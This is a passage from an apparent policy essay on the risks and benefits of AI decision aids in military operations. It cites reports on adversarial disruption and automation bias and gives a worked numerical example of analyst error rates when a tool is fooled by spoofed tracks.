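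They give the Chinese ship as an example of the risk of combining different kinds of data. The case shows that a system with access to both secret and open sources can reach a false conclusion, but no attacker is known to have caused the error, so it is weak evidence that an enemy could produce one at will. Falsified ship positions are better evidence that corrupted public data can mislead the people and software that rely on it.

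The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI has the same kinds of weakness as other computer systems, but that interference with it matters more once commanders depend on it. Speed and opaque software also leave more room for human error. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office, finds that research on strategic stability has paid little attention to the effects of disrupting these systems.

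There is also a serious argument that the tools improve human judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that training can reduce automation bias and that AI may help militaries make better decisions. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, accepts that AI improves commanders' awareness of a situation but wants humans to verify lethal actions. He also wants reports after each operation on where the AI's choices worked and where they failed, which would supply some of the cases that accident investigations leave out.

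Both sides could be right about the same tool. Suppose an analyst working alone mislabels 10 per cent of tracks. Her error rate is the same for spoofed tracks because she uses a camera that the spoofing doesn't affect. A tool mislabels 4 per cent of genuine tracks but every spoofed one. If 20 of 1,000 tracks are spoofed, she makes about 100 errors alone and about 59 if she always follows the tool. Her total falls by two-fifths, but her errors on the spoofed tracks rise from two to 20. If the tool showed her the sensor conflict on those 20, and she checked the camera for them and followed the tool on the rest, she would make about 41 errors.
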